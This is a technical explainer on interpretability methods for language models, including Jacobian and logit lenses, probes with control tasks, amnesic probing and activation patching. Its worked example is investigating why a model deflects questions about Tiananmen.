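If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens also returns mostly noise.

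The lens averages the Jacobian over prompts, so a reading reflects an activation's average effect on token scores. In an invented example, an activation has a component for France. On a prompt that asks for a capital, slightly increasing this component raises the score of "Paris" by 2 and that of "France" by 0.4. On nine other prompts, it raises "France" by 0.4 and leaves "Paris" unchanged. The Jacobian from the first prompt alone would rank "Paris" first, although the model has not yet computed the answer. Averaged over all ten prompts, the effects are 0.4 for "France" and 0.2 for "Paris", so the lens returns "France".

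The average also gives every token a direction at each layer, the one in which changing the activation raises that token's average score the most. Combinations of up to 25 of these directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, so a list of top words covers a small part of what the model has stored in them.

### Slopes, regressions and thresholds

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compares the Jacobian lens with regression-based lenses such as the tuned lens. A regression picks up whatever tends to follow the activation, whereas a Jacobian measures what would change if the activation changed slightly. In Pearl's terms, the Jacobian measures the effect of an intervention,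 although the intervention is tiny and its effect is averaged over many prompts.

The difference is smaller in theory than this suggests. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis of the lens, f(h) is the average final vector from the current position onward, as a function of the activation h. For any smooth distribution of activations with density p, integration by parts gives

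average Jacobian of f = −average of f(h) × (gradient of log p(h))ᵀ

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the gradient of log p is a linear function of h, and the right side becomes

Cov(f(h), h) × Cov(h)⁻¹

This is the formula for the slope of a least-squares regression. The average Jacobian therefore differs from a regression on the same target only if the activations are not Gaussian. (The tuned lens has a different target, the probabilities of the next token, so it would differ anyway.)

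Real activations are far from Gaussian, so the regression slope and the average Jacobian can differ greatly. Suppose a signal for political sensitivity is always either 0 or 1, and a later layer produces a refusal whenever the signal exceeds 0.5. The regression slope is 1, because refusal follows the signal perfectly. The Jacobian is 0 on every prompt, because a tiny change to a signal at 0 or 1 doesn't cross the threshold. The Jacobian lens would therefore not show the refusal early, whereas a tuned lens might. But it would also fail to show that the signal causes the refusal, although changing the signal from 1 to 0 would prevent it.

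Averaging also causes a problem when comparing topics. The investigator applies the same matrix J to both topics, and J is averaged over ordinary text, so the lens estimates what a component tends to do across contexts. Explaining a deflection requires knowing what the component did on that particular prompt. An effect that occurs only in questions about Chinese politics nearly disappears in the average, as it does in the tuned lens's influence scores. A component that usually leads to the word "forbidden" may also do nothing on the prompt being studied.

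The average doesn't weight all contexts equally either. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs the two positions were close together, and in others one position affected, or was affected by, many other positions. When the researchers built the lens from only the strongest 20 percent of pairs, the average number of places where an expected concept appeared among the top ten tokens rose from 18.7 to 22.1. It did not rise for questions that require two steps of recall. The count also doesn't include wrong words, so the filtered lens may just return more concepts overall, whether or not they are correct.

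### Swapping intermediate concepts

The best evidence for the lens comes from questions with an unstated intermediate step. When a Claude model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 and 3, and be otherwise unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

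They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, picking the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If the swap only damaged the model, it would rarely produce the specific wrong answer that fits the replacement.

The direction for "ant" might contain part of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. If both swaps worked by changing the answer, they should take effect at the same depth, but the swap of the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier.

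They also tested whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of the representation. For each middle step, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it through different clues, and subtracted the average for all middle steps. They split the result into a part built from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part had only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61 percent of 90 questions, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's lens directions at their original values, so most of its effect passed through those directions.

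This is strong evidence that some readings name variables the model uses, but another experiment in the same paper shows that a correct reading can be irrelevant to a task. The researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish without naming the language. For Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever they asked. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when they asked for the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

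Information can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. The model broke lines of text at about the right width, but numbers for the line's length appeared among the lens's top tokens only when a question required the length. On a Tiananmen question, the lens might show "censorship" even though the refusal depends on something else, or the model might refuse through a well-trained routine without any such word appearing in the lens.

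### Replications on open models

The weights of the Claude models are not public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments exactly. Nanda and two junior researchers tried them on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on only 25 short prompts. The multilingual experiments worked for both readings and swaps, and the lens also identified the intended words behind typos. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda says could be because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker.

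For two-step recall, swapping the middle step had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more. That fits an explanation Nanda had considered for the original results, that "France" and "Paris" share a general French component. Swapping "France" would then change "Paris" directly, without a separate step from country to capital. The difference in depth in Claude is evidence against this explanation, but the Qwen results are not. Nanda suspects that the questions given to Qwen were too easy.

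*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) provides better support from an open model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the lens shows "Texas" both at the token "Dallas" and at the last token. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Across many such questions, swaps at the city's name could redirect 92 to 98 percent of answers. The lens could read the state or country just as well at the last token, but the model did not use it there.

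In a topic comparison, an edit at the last token before the answer may fail even if the model used the concept at an earlier position, so the investigator should also try editing at the topic's name.

In an informal test on the two smallest versions of GPT-2, a researcher compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smallest model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

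The result is weak evidence about the Claude experiments. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and predicting the next token is the task it suits best. The test also didn't cover unstated middle steps, which such small models may rarely compute. However, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which it should be good at. When the researcher left the first 32 positions out of the fitting, its average median rank in the early layers improved from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still did worse than the logit lens. A newly fitted lens therefore needs testing on questions with known middle steps before anyone uses it on a topic contrast.

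Nanda is convinced that large models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it, but he expects the lens to miss some concepts and return many false positives. Errors in a direction should matter more for edits than for readings, because editing along an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept and also changes whatever else the direction contains. Nanda would use the lens early in an investigation to suggest explanations, and considers it less useful for confirming them. Fitting the lens takes little compute, since ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000.

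### Concepts with no usable direction

The lens can return only single tokens, so it has no entry for a concept that takes several. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva 7B, an Italian model, prompts containing a falsehood. When the model went along with the falsehood, they looked for the true answer among the top ten lens tokens. They classed the truth as not represented in six cases, but in five of these the true answer was not a single token. Likewise, if a name such as "Tiananmen" takes several tokens, its absence from a reading doesn't show that the model fails to represent it.

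A model's vocabulary can also help, as with Qwen, which has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including "what does it mean". Nanda and his colleagues found this token and three similar ones in readings of ambiguous sentences. When they steered the model away from these tokens, it was less likely to recognize puns and other wordplay. They call the finding preliminary, but it is a good reason to read the Chinese tokens as well as the English ones when studying a Chinese model.

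Some single words have no usable direction either. Zahedi and colleagues tried to change Gemma's answers by swapping one word in the question for another. This worked for 73 percent of pairs when the model named a country's capital and 45 percent when it named the company behind a product, but almost never when it gave an antonym or a French translation. But copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other word succeeded 80 to 88 percent of the time on those last two tasks, so the activation did contain the word.

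Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower in the lens at their own position. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that this is because the lens averages a word's effects across contexts. "France" has similar effects in most contexts, while the effects of "flat", which has 24 senses, partly cancel out. If they are right, the lens should detect the name of a country more easily than a word like "sensitive", which people use about skin, instruments and politics.

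The right direction for an edit also depends on the edit's purpose. Zahedi and colleagues could make Gemma output a chosen word by adding the logit lens's direction for that word at the last token from about layer 7 of 34. The Jacobian lens's direction worked reliably only from layers 22 to 30. At layer 8, the two directions for the same word were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.06, so an edit that fails with one may succeed with the other.

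In Minerva, the choice of lens mattered less. Among 29 prompts where the model repeated a falsehood, the Jacobian lens showed the truth in 25 and the logit lens in 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the false word in those 25 cases. By an automated count, this restored the true answer in 13 cases with the Jacobian lens's direction and in 12 with the logit lens's. Human annotators accepted 11 of the Jacobian lens's corrections. Removing a random direction restored the true answer in none of the cases.

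### Five instructions for the same passage

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, examined how readings depend on what a task requires, mainly in Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt began with a table that assigned letters to four languages, followed by a passage in one of them. It ended with one of five instructions:

| Prompt type | Instruction | Role of the passage's language |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Continue the passage | Needed to continue, but never named |
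| Report | Name the language of the passage | The answer |
| Flexible | Give the letter for the passage's language | Needed to find the answer |
| Control | Say whether the passage contains a question mark | Not needed |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its letter | Not needed |

The prompts were identical up to the instruction, including the table that names the correct language, so differences in the readings had to come from the instruction. When Mazaheri deliberately printed the table in some types of prompt but not others, the main effect grew by 26 percent. Topic comparisons have the same weakness if one prompt contains a word like "banned" and its match does not.

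Across 200 passages, the lens ranked the language's name higher on the flexible prompts than on the control prompts, although the model answered 94 percent of both correctly. In all four models tested, the name also ranked higher when the model had to work out the language than on the supplied prompts, which provided one. The difference therefore wasn't only because the model had to use the table.

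A probe gave a different result. Mazaheri trained one linear classifier on four of the prompt types together, leaving out the supplied prompts. It picked the correct language out of 20 for 57.5 percent of control prompts and 80.8 percent of report prompts. With shuffled labels, the same procedure reached 9 percent. The language was therefore decodable even in the control prompts, where the model only had to look for a question mark.

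Readings can also differ between prompts that a model treats alike. Davide and Collovà gave Minerva 124 pairs of prompts, each pair made up of a risky request and a harmless control. The model complied with both requests in 59 pairs and refused both as a precaution in 20. Even so, lens scores for words of caution and compliance separated the risky prompts from the controls in two of the 12 risk categories. An investigator who compared only those readings might have expected the model to treat the paired requests differently, though it often treated them the same.

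### Percentile ranks and depth

How far a word has moved in the lens depends on how one measures its position. Mazaheri's main measure was the percentile rank, which is comparable between vocabularies of different sizes:

R = 1 − (number of tokens ranked above the word) / (vocabulary size − 1)

The trouble is that R saturates, meaning that it barely changes near the top of the list. Qwen3.6-27B has 248,320 tokens, so a word can rank far too low for anyone to notice it and still score above 0.99. Mazaheri also used the negative logarithm of the rank, L = −log₁₀(rank), which keeps the differences near the top:

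| Rank of the word | R | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.9999 | −1.4 |
| 1,155 | 0.9953 | −3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9597 | −4.0 |

The third row is a real case from one control prompt. At layer 45, the correct language ranked 1,155th, although its R of 0.9953 looks like a strong reading. None of the top tokens had anything to do with language.

The two measures lead to different conclusions about depth. The gap between flexible and control prompts was largest at layer 26 of 64 by R, but at layer 41 by L. To find the layer at which information about the language reaches the end of the prompt, Mazaheri replaced the activations there, one layer at a time, with those from a run on a passage in another language. He then used the lens to check, three to five layers later, whether the new language had appeared. Measured by L, the effect of copying at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest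 effect at any tested layer below 36. Measured by R, the ratio was only 1.1 to 2.7, and the uncertainty intervals all included 1.

R alone therefore shows no particular depth at which the language arrives, but L suggests that attention brings it to the end of the prompt in a window in the middle of the model. A separate test that measured answers instead of lens readings also found a window, at layers 36 to 42. In Gemma 4 31B, the same test found an effect at a similar relative depth, about 60 percent of the way through.

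For a topic contrast, this means comparing log ranks or log-probabilities, and printing the actual ranks.

### Readout size and effect on the answer

Mazaheri's most important experiment compared how far an edit moved the lens reading with how far it moved the answer. Suppose the passage is in Japanese, and a table assigns K to Japanese and Z to Turkish. The researcher copies in part of the computation from a run on a Turkish passage that came with a different table. If the model uses the copied language, it should look up Turkish in the original table and answer Z.

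When Mazaheri copied the residual stream at layer 39, the model switched to the predicted letter in 29 of 80 pairs. Copying only the attention output at that layer also moved the lens readout strongly toward the new language, but the model switched to the predicted letter in just 1 pair.

Counting switches can hide smaller effects, so Mazaheri also measured how much the predicted letter's score rose relative to the other wrong letters. Edits to the residual stream, the attention output and a single attention head, all at layer 39, moved the new language's L by amounts within 12 percent of one another (1.63 to 1.83). But the letter's score rose by 2.56 with the residual stream edit and by only 0.44 and 0.35 with the other two, a 7.4-fold difference between the largest and smallest. Within each kind of edit, the correlation between the change in L and the change in the score was at most 0.27.

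The lens direction still affected the model's behavior. When Mazaheri removed the new language's lens direction from the copied residual stream, the model gave the predicted letter 19 to 46 percent less often. Removing an equally large part along a random direction had almost no effect. However, the size of the lens reading didn't indicate how much the lens direction affected the model's answers.

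The 7.4-fold difference comes from one model, one task and one way of pairing the passages, so the mismatch could be larger or smaller for refusals. But one clear mismatch is enough to show that the size of a reading is not a general measure of causal influence. If "forbidden" ranks 3,000th on a question about Kent State and third on the matching question about Tiananmen, the concept could still cause nearly all of the deflection or almost none of it.

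## Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The investigator chooses the property, so a probe can cover one like "this question is politically sensitive in China", whereas a lens returns only tokens. Suppose a model deflects sensitive questions, and a probe at layer 15 distinguishes them from neutral ones with 98 percent accuracy. This accuracy doesn't establish that the model computes whether a question is sensitive and deflects because of the result. Even a simple probe may learn the distinction itself from other information in the activations, and the model may compute sensitivity without using it.

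### Training a linear probe

The investigator labels a set of prompts, say 1 for sensitive and 0 for neutral, runs the model on each and saves one activation h per prompt. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) takes the activation at the last token. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages its scores over all tokens. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, plus an offset b:

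p(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training chooses w and b to minimize

−(average of log p(correct label)) + α × ‖w‖²

where the last term penalizes large weights. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The investigator then measures the probe's accuracy on prompts that were not in the training set.

A linear probe's accuracy on its training prompts is no evidence that the activations encode the labels if there are fewer prompts than entries in the activation. Write the n activations as the rows of a matrix H with d columns. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, which requires n ≤ d, the equation Hw = y has a solution w for every list of labels y. For example, with the activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), the weights (y₁, y₂, 0) give the scores y₁ and y₂. A linear probe on 64 such activations, each with 4,096 entries, can perfectly fit any of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ways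 to assign two labels to the prompts.

Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem if they share features with the training prompts, such as topics, that let the probe memorize labels. Suppose an investigator words 16 topics in 20 ways each and puts some wordings of every topic in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn a separate label for each topic, such as 1 for Tiananmen and 0 for Kent State. It would do nearly as well if the investigator had chosen at random which topics to label sensitive.

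### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a measurement. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. For comparison they made a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Run" might count as an adjective throughout. Training ELMo can't have taught it these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. They define

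selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The other task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "the" depends on "dog" in "the dog". In the control version, each distinct word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The bilinear probe in the table is equivalent to a linear probe, but for pairs of words. The other probes are MLPs with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules.

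| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

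On part of speech, the MLPs were hardly more accurate than the linear probe but far better at learning random tags. Even the linear probe got 71 percent of the random tags right. Cutting the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, but it mostly didn't help.

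Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. For part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Earlier studies had also found higher accuracy on the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily identify the word from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and guess its tag from that. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. For dependencies, the bilinear probe was more accurate and more selective on the first layer, while the one-layer MLP was more accurate on the first and more selective on the second.

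An investigator who compares probe accuracies to find the layer that "represents sensitivity" may therefore pick the layer where names are easiest to decode.

### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to preferring weaker probes. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

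I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A probe's average loss, measured in bits, is never below H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding structure in the activations, and there is no reason to penalize memorization, since learning words is part of learning a language.

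If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle recover a sentence from its activations, so the activations contain the same information about any property as the sentence does. The activations for a question about Tiananmen would then carry the same information about political sensitivity in a model that censors the topic as in one that does not, and measuring that information would not help an investigator tell the models apart. Pimentel and colleagues accept this equivalence between activations and sentences, and conclude that researchers should define and measure how easily a probe can extract a property.

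Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose such a measure. They calculate how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a first block of labels at full cost. Both sides train the same probe on that block, the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this with all the labels sent so far:

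length = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, from a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. Without a probe, encoding the labels of 64 prompts takes 64 bits when there are two possible labels. If a probe trained on the first eight prompts gives each of the other 56 correct labels a probability of 0.9, the total is 8 + 56 × 0.15, or about 16.5 bits. Random labels would take 64 bits or more, because the probe couldn't predict them better than chance.

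Description length can distinguish real tags from random ones even where selectivity fails. At ELMo's input layer, an MLP with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 versus 93.7 percent), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs at that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. A topic study can roughly approximate this measure by training the probe on 8, 16 and 32 prompts and reporting how quickly its accuracy rises.

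The debate did not produce an agreed measure. *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity if they report only one, and recommends weighing the two together. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe learned 74 percent of the random labels, although its other tests had suggested that this probe learned the least by itself. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone.

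Selectivity and description length both measure how activations relate to labels. Neither involves the model's output, so a highly selective probe can detect a property that the model does not use.

### Properties that a task never needs

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks encode properties that don't help with their task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense, using different verbs for training and testing so that the probes couldn't rely on memorized verbs.

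In one type of network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate when tense had been useless and 82.9 percent accurate when tense had varied. The results were similar for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural (78.8 and 79.5 percent). Guessing would be 50 percent accurate in each case.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 61 and 64 percent, which was still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

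In an artificial task, networks had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance. They did worse on networks with smaller activations, so a small network may be less likely to keep information that the task doesn't require.

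These networks predate current language models, but the same thing happens in large language models. Mazaheri's probe, for example, could often identify the language of a passage when the model only had to look for a question mark. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If a suitable probe can't find sensitivity at any layer, that is evidence against an explanation based on sensitivity, but finding it doesn't test the explanation.

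### Amnesic probing

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe and removed its direction from the activations. For a direction w of length 1, this means replacing h with

h − (w · h) × w

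They then trained a new probe on the result, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes several directions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly in this test, where it could see the word it was predicting.

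| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
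| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property hurt BERT's performance (p = 0.87 for the rank correlation). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the number of directions removed varied greatly among them. Phrase boundaries are better evidence. Probes found them with more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, but removing them didn't make BERT any worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using them in earlier layers.

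In the first row, removing dependencies lowered accuracy by 87 points. But it also removed 738 of 768 directions, and the random control, which removed the same number, lowered accuracy nearly as much. When BERT had to predict words it couldn't see, accuracy was 4.7 percent after either removal. By the researchers' own rule, that result is not evidence that BERT uses dependencies.

A property may also matter most at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode. For unseen words, removing part-of-speech information (12 tags) did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could decode it accurately only toward the last layers.

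### What a removal takes with it

Removing the direction a probe finds can damage a model that never used the probed property, because that direction may also carry correlated features that the model does use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can give weight to correlated features even when the property's own features would allow perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes trained to leave the widest possible gap between examples with and without the property.

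Suppose a model refuses whenever the first entry of an activation, which represents danger, is positive. The second entry is 2 for questions about China and −2 for questions about the United States, and the model ignores it. If the dangerous prompts in the probe's training set were more often about China, the probe for "China" might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing it has these effects on two equally dangerous requests:

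| Request | Activation before | Activation after | Model's response after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About China | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | Answers |
| About the United States | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | Refuses |

The investigator would wrongly conclude that the model had refused the first request because it was about China. Removing a random direction would probably not reveal the mistake, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it would barely change either entry.

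Kumar and colleagues tested concept removal on classifiers that could not have used the concept, because it never varied in their training data. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negative words such as "nobody". Repeatedly removing this concept reduced the classifier to guessing, except when negative words and contradictions were uncorrelated in the probe's training data. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negative words. A probe for topic should therefore be trained on balanced prompts, with as many dangerous requests about one country as about the other.

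More precise methods avoid some of the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. With the original method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three. The paper then tested mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. Removing part of speech (45 tags) this way lowered BERT's accuracy from 94 to 65 percent, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94. LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use, lowered accuracy to 71 percent.

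BERT therefore probably uses parts of speech, though the original 82-point drop greatly exaggerated how much. But the objection of Kumar and colleagues also applies to mean projection, because a difference between averages still includes everything that correlates with the label. The control is also easy to pass when it removes only a few random directions. A stricter control would remove the direction for an unrelated property that a probe can read equally well.

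### Controls in current work

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the way to check whether a probe has learned the task by itself. Recent studies use several other controls, which rule out different errors.

One control is to train the same probe on a model with random weights, as *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) does with Mistral 7B. A random network still passes on much of its input, so whatever a probe can read there did not require training. When Voita and Titov randomized every part of ELMo above its word vectors, a probe still identified 95.7 percent of parts of speech, compared with 97.8 percent in the trained model. Names such as "Tiananmen" and "Kent State" should be just as easy to separate in a random network. A weaker control, in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), replaces the activations with random vectors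 of the same variance. Those vectors contain nothing about the text, so the control mainly shows how much a probe can gain from label frequencies.

An investigator can compare a direction that comes from other prompts with random directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for directions meant to separate test prompts from ordinary use. It measured AUC, the probability that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other. The real directions reached at least 0.7, and random ones averaged about 0.5 in all six models. An average near 0.5 is guaranteed for random directions, since reversing a direction with an AUC of 0.6 gives one with 0.4, so the informative result is that their AUCs also varied little. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore compares its results with the spread of each control as well as the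 average. Comparing a probe with random directions still can't show whether it detects testing or merely a difference in style between two collections of prompts.

A more direct way to address that problem is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. The prompts came from XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" All the tests used types of prompt that were missing from the training set. The probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

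On prompts from another source, the gap shrank. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text-only classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, so they were detecting the appearance of harm as well as harm itself. Tsatsos also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which classifiers that only counted words detected malicious requests as well as probes did. Tsatsos did not measure whether the models refused anything, so the better results on XSTest don't show that the models use what the probes detect.

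For a topic contrast, the equivalent is to hold out whole topics. A probe trained on Tiananmen and three other sensitive topics, along with neutral ones, should also classify a held-out sensitive topic correctly. If it does, it detects something the sensitive topics share, though this may only be that they all concern China. The investigator should also repeat the procedure with arbitrary groups. Eight topics can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, so if the real split gives the highest accuracy on held-out topics, the p-value is 1/35, or 0.03. The work on Chinese models covered later uses probes for an irrelevant distinction, such as food versus technology, for a similar purpose.

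### Control tasks for readouts without a probe

Neighbor lists, association scores and most lens readings use no probe that could memorize labels. But the investigator chooses the words, the layer and the interpretation, which leaves just as much room to find a pattern that isn't there. Having another model do the interpretation may not help. Joshi and colleagues point out that automated descriptions of a model's features can score well even when the features are random.

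These readouts can have control tasks too:

| Readout | Shuffled topics | Random vectors | Unrelated topic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor list | Neighbors of a direction computed after reassigning topics to the two groups | Neighbors of random vectors | Lists for two topics that the model treats alike |
| Association score | Score after reassigning topic names to the two sets | Score with random vectors in place of the topics' vectors | Score for two sets of topics that the model treats alike |
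| Lens reading | Difference in token scores after swapping labels within pairs | Top tokens for random activations | Difference in token scores for two topics that the model treats alike |

Shuffling whole topics can rule out chance as the explanation for a difference, but not a confound such as country or period.

Random vectors show what a method returns when there is nothing to find. They should have the same averages and correlations between entries as real activations. For token vectors, a better control is real tokens that match the topic's tokens in other ways. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) matches its control tokens on frequency, number of characters, vector length and type of token. It also trains a probe on those features alone to see how much they explain. If matched tokens are just as close to "banned" as "Tiananmen" is, rarity or spelling could account for the result.

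Unrelated pairs are the most demanding control, because they test whether a reading is associated with the model's behavior. Suppose the lens gives "forbidden" a log-probability 2.6 higher on a deflected Chinese topic than on its American match. The investigator then measures the same difference on 40 other pairs of Chinese and American topics, such as floods, elections and sports scandals, that the model discusses plainly. If the difference is at least 2.6 in four of them, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(40 + 1), or 0.12. The reading would then be weak evidence even of an association with the deflection, since the lens gives similar readings for several topics that the model doesn't deflect.

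## Testing a reading by intervention

A reading that passes every control described so far is still only associated with the deflection. To test whether it explains the deflection, an investigator has to change the model's activations and see what the model writes. If a representation explains a topic contrast, changing it should shrink the contrast and leave the model's other behavior unchanged.

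Before intervening, it helps to write down a prediction that can fail, so that the investigator can't later pick whichever layer, direction or measure happened to work. Suppose a model deflects 75 percent of questions about Tiananmen and 3 percent of matched questions about Kent State, and a lens shows "forbidden" at layer 20 only on the Tiananmen questions. The investigator might predict that removing the direction for "forbidden" at that layer, at the last token before the answer, will reduce the gap in deflection rates from 72 points to below 20, while the model still refuses at least 90 percent of dangerous requests.

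### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of saving an activation while a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then writes "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation matters for recalling where a landmark is. For a topic contrast, the steps are:

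1. Clean run: run the Tiananmen question, save the activations and record the logits.
2. Corrupted run: run the matched Kent State question and record the logits. (The name is conventional, and nothing is wrong with this prompt.)
3. Patched run: run the Kent State question again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. Later layers compute the rest as usual.

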